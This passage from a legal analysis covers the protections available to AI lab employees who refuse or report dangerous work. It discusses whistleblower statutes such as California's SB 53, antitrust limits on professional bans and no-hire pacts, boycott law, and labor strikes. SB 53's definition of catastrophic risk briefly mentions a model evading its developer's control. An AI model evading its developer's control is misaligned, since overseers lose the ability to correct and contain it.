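A researcher who is fired for refusing can lose a great deal of money. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. Many AI workers also need their employer to sponsor their visa, so losing the job could force them to leave the country.

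### Laws that protect warnings

Most recent laws and bills on AI whistleblowers protect people who report a danger, not people who refuse to work on it.

| Law | Reporting a danger that breaks no law | Refusing an illegal order | Refusing lawful but dangerous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | No | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Yes, for some safety staff | Not mentioned | No |
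| New York's general whistleblower law | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Federal AI whistleblower bill | Yes, if the company hasn't responded appropriately | No | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | No | Left to national law | Left to national law |

The campaign for these laws grew out of a dispute at OpenAI. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, but the risks they feared weren't illegal.

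California's legislature met part of that demand with SB 53. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk. This means a risk that a single incident of a listed type, such as a model evading its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. These employees can report the risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act.

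California's SB 53 gives whistleblower protection only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that this phrase could cover much of a lab's staff or just part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors aren't protected, although labs often hire them to test models. The state can fine a lab at most $10,000 for retaliation, so an employee's own lawsuit is the more serious threat.

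Suppose a safety researcher believes that the next training run could produce a system nobody can control. She tells the attorney general and also refuses to work on the run. The company can't legally punish her for the report. But if it fires her and she sues, it can win by proving that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason, and her refusal may count as one.

California's older whistleblower law might help her more. The law, as reproduced on FindLaw, forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a law or regulation. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. If her managers told her to skip a test the company had promised in its framework, they would arguably be ordering her to break state law, and she could refuse. No court seems to have ruled on this argument. The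 protection would also cover only what the company promises in its framework, which it can rewrite as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

A researcher who refuses alone has the best chance of legal protection in New York. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. A researcher in a lab's New York office could argue that building superintelligence poses such a danger.

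The main obstacle is the word "specific". When federal courts interpret the same phrase in government whistleblower cases, they consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. Extinction is as bad as a harm can be, but experts disagree widely about its likelihood, and nobody can say when it would happen. A researcher who could point to test results from a particular model would have a much stronger case than one with a general fear of the technology.

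The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide, including contractors, when they report dangers to regulators, Congress or their own managers. A worker who won a retaliation case would get the job back with double back pay.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bill doesn't protect people who refuse orders. It recommends protecting those who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state AI law, similar to the protection federal employees already have. Even this amendment wouldn't help someone who refuses to build superintelligence, because building it is legal.

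In June 2026 the bill was still in the committee that had received it more than a year earlier, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House's draft Great American AI Act also has whistleblower protections, but it would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That could take away some of what Californians gained from SB 53.

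In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act since August 2026. Ganz and Koch note that authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. The directive does not create a right to refuse work, but European employers usually need a reason to dismiss someone.

Some European courts have also taken conscience into account. In 1989 Germany's Federal Labor Court heard the case of a doctor at a drug company who refused to work on an anti-nausea drug because it might keep soldiers fighting after exposure to radiation in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must respect a genuine conflict of conscience when it assigns work, but may dismiss the employee if it has nothing else for them to do. A frontier lab with many projects would find it hard to claim that it had no other work for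 a researcher.

### When a professional ban restrains trade

A professional ban is meant to make it easier for each member to refuse by having all members refuse together. But the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a professional code can count as an agreement among competitors. The government can sue, and so can anyone whose business the agreement harms. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses.

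The National Society of Professional Engineers' code forbade members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed structures could kill people. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to weigh this argument. Congress had decided that competition benefits the public, so an association could not defend its rule by claiming that competition was dangerous.

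That is an awkward precedent for critics of superintelligence, who often argue that competition between labs makes them reckless. A court could distinguish the two cases because the engineers' rule protected their fees, while AI researchers would be giving up well-paid work. The justices also left room for ethical rules that regulate competition without suppressing it, but it is unclear whether a ban on an entire kind of research could qualify.

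The AMA has lost antitrust cases over its own code. In 1979 the Federal Trade Commission found that the AMA had illegally restricted doctors' advertising and the terms on which they could work for organizations such as health plans. An appeals court largely agreed, and the Supreme Court split evenly in 1982, which left the commission's order in place. The AMA could still discipline doctors for deceptive advertising.

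In another case, chiropractors sued over an AMA rule that discouraged doctors from working with them. The AMA said it was protecting patients from unscientific treatment. A federal appeals court ruled against it in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990), partly because the AMA hadn't shown that a milder measure, such as educating the public, would have been inadequate. An association that banned work on superintelligence could also be asked to show that milder measures would be inadequate. It might reply that educating the public doesn't stop a lab from doing the work.

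Nobody seems to have brought an antitrust case against the medical ban on taking part in executions. One reason may be that states have usually found a doctor to take part anyway.

Government boards aren't automatically exempt from antitrust law. The dental board that lost in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) had told non-dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. It needed active state supervision to be exempt, because practicing dentists, who competed in that market, held six of its eight seats. A federal licensing board for AI engineers would be safer, because the Sherman Act doesn't apply to the federal government.

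### Boycotts for a political cause

The First Amendment protects some boycotts that would otherwise be illegal. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped shopping at white-owned stores to demand racial equality. The merchants sued and won more than $1 million in the state courts. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court overturned the award and ruled that the First Amendment protects a nonviolent boycott meant to bring about political change.

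But in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court ruled against a boycott by lawyers in Washington, DC. About 100 lawyers whom the city paid to defend poor people had stopped accepting new cases in 1983 until it raised their fees. They said low pay was depriving their clients of a proper defense, which may well have been true. The Court treated the boycott as price-fixing because the lawyers stood to profit from it, whereas the Mississippi boycotters had sought no special advantage for themselves.

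AI researchers who refuse work because they fear human extinction would have a motive closer to the Mississippi boycotters' than to the lawyers'. But the boycotters were customers, while the researchers, like the lawyers, would be withholding their own services. Opponents would also look for a commercial motive, and might find one if a lab that had fallen behind encouraged a boycott of the leader's work. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether competitors may refuse work together for a purely moral reason.

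*Claiborne Hardware* more clearly protects attempts to stigmatize people. Organizers of the boycott wrote down the names of Black shoppers who ignored it, read them out at meetings and printed them in a newsletter. The Court ruled that speech doesn't lose its protection just because it embarrasses people or pressures them to act. Geoffrey Miller's plan to make AGI researchers feel ashamed of their work is therefore probably legal, as long as his supporters don't threaten violence or spread damaging lies.

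### Expelling members or refusing to hire them

Expulsion from a professional association looks like the safest of the available collective measures under US law, because it has little practical effect. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that expelling a business from a buying cooperative isn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that competitors need. By that test, the Association for Computing Machinery could probably expel a member lawfully, since labs don't require membership.

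The legal risk grows with the severity of the penalty. If the association also barred the researcher from the field's main conferences, or if employers began to require its certificate, a court would be more likely to see the expulsion as an attack on the researcher's livelihood. An organization founded specifically to oppose superintelligence would have a stronger legal defense, because the First Amendment gives groups with a message some freedom to choose their members, but people who build superintelligence would be unlikely to join it.

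An agreement among labs not to hire people who had worked on superintelligence would be the legally riskiest measure. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies for agreeing not to recruit one another's staff. Four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees. Since 2016 the department has treated such agreements as possible crimes when they are not part of a larger, legitimate collaboration between the companies.

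The labs could say that they were protecting humanity, not holding down wages. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1941, when dress designers had agreed not to sell to stores that stocked copies of their designs. The Court held that even if the copying was wrong, private companies could not set up their own system to punish it. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court told college sports officials that organizations wanting an exemption for their social aims should ask Congress.

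A lab can refuse to hire such people if it makes that decision on its own. Labs can also lobby together for a law against building superintelligence, because the First Amendment protects joint appeals to the government, even by competitors.

### Could employees strike against superintelligence?

Employees have a right to act together that professional associations and companies lack. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private-sector workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962, the Supreme Court ruled in favor of seven Baltimore machinists whose employer had fired them in 1959 after they walked out of a freezing workshop. Congress has also exempted ordinary strikes from antitrust law, as long as the workers pursue their own interests and don't conspire with another company.

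It is uncertain whether the law would protect a strike over what a company builds. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board refused to protect nursing home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had acted for the patients rather than themselves. AI researchers could argue that a superintelligence would kill them too, but the board might decide that a danger they share with everyone else has nothing to do with their jobs.

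Strikers would have a better case if they also objected to AI taking over their own work, which is a traditional reason to strike. Hollywood screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. Researchers whose labs are automating research could make a similar demand, and meeting it might slow the AI development they fear.

Even a protected strike has serious limits:

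- **Who can join:** the law doesn't protect supervisors or managers, which could exclude many of the senior researchers whose refusal would matter most.
- **What they must give up:** employees generally can't refuse one task while accepting pay for the rest. Researchers would have to stop all their work, not just their work on superintelligence.
- **Who replaces them:** in an ordinary strike the company can't fire the strikers, but it can hire permanent replacements and make the strikers wait for an opening.

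After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the strike's purely political motive didn't remove the usual limits on judges' power to order strikers back to work. Those limits apply only to court orders, so they wouldn't stop a lab from firing strikers if the labor board refused to protect their strike.

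The dockworkers' union lost a second case that year, brought by an importer of Russian wood. The Court ruled that the union had illegally harmed American companies that had no part in its dispute with the Soviet Union, and that the First Amendment was no defense. A union at a cloud company could face the same problem if it called a strike to pressure an AI lab that rented the company's computers.
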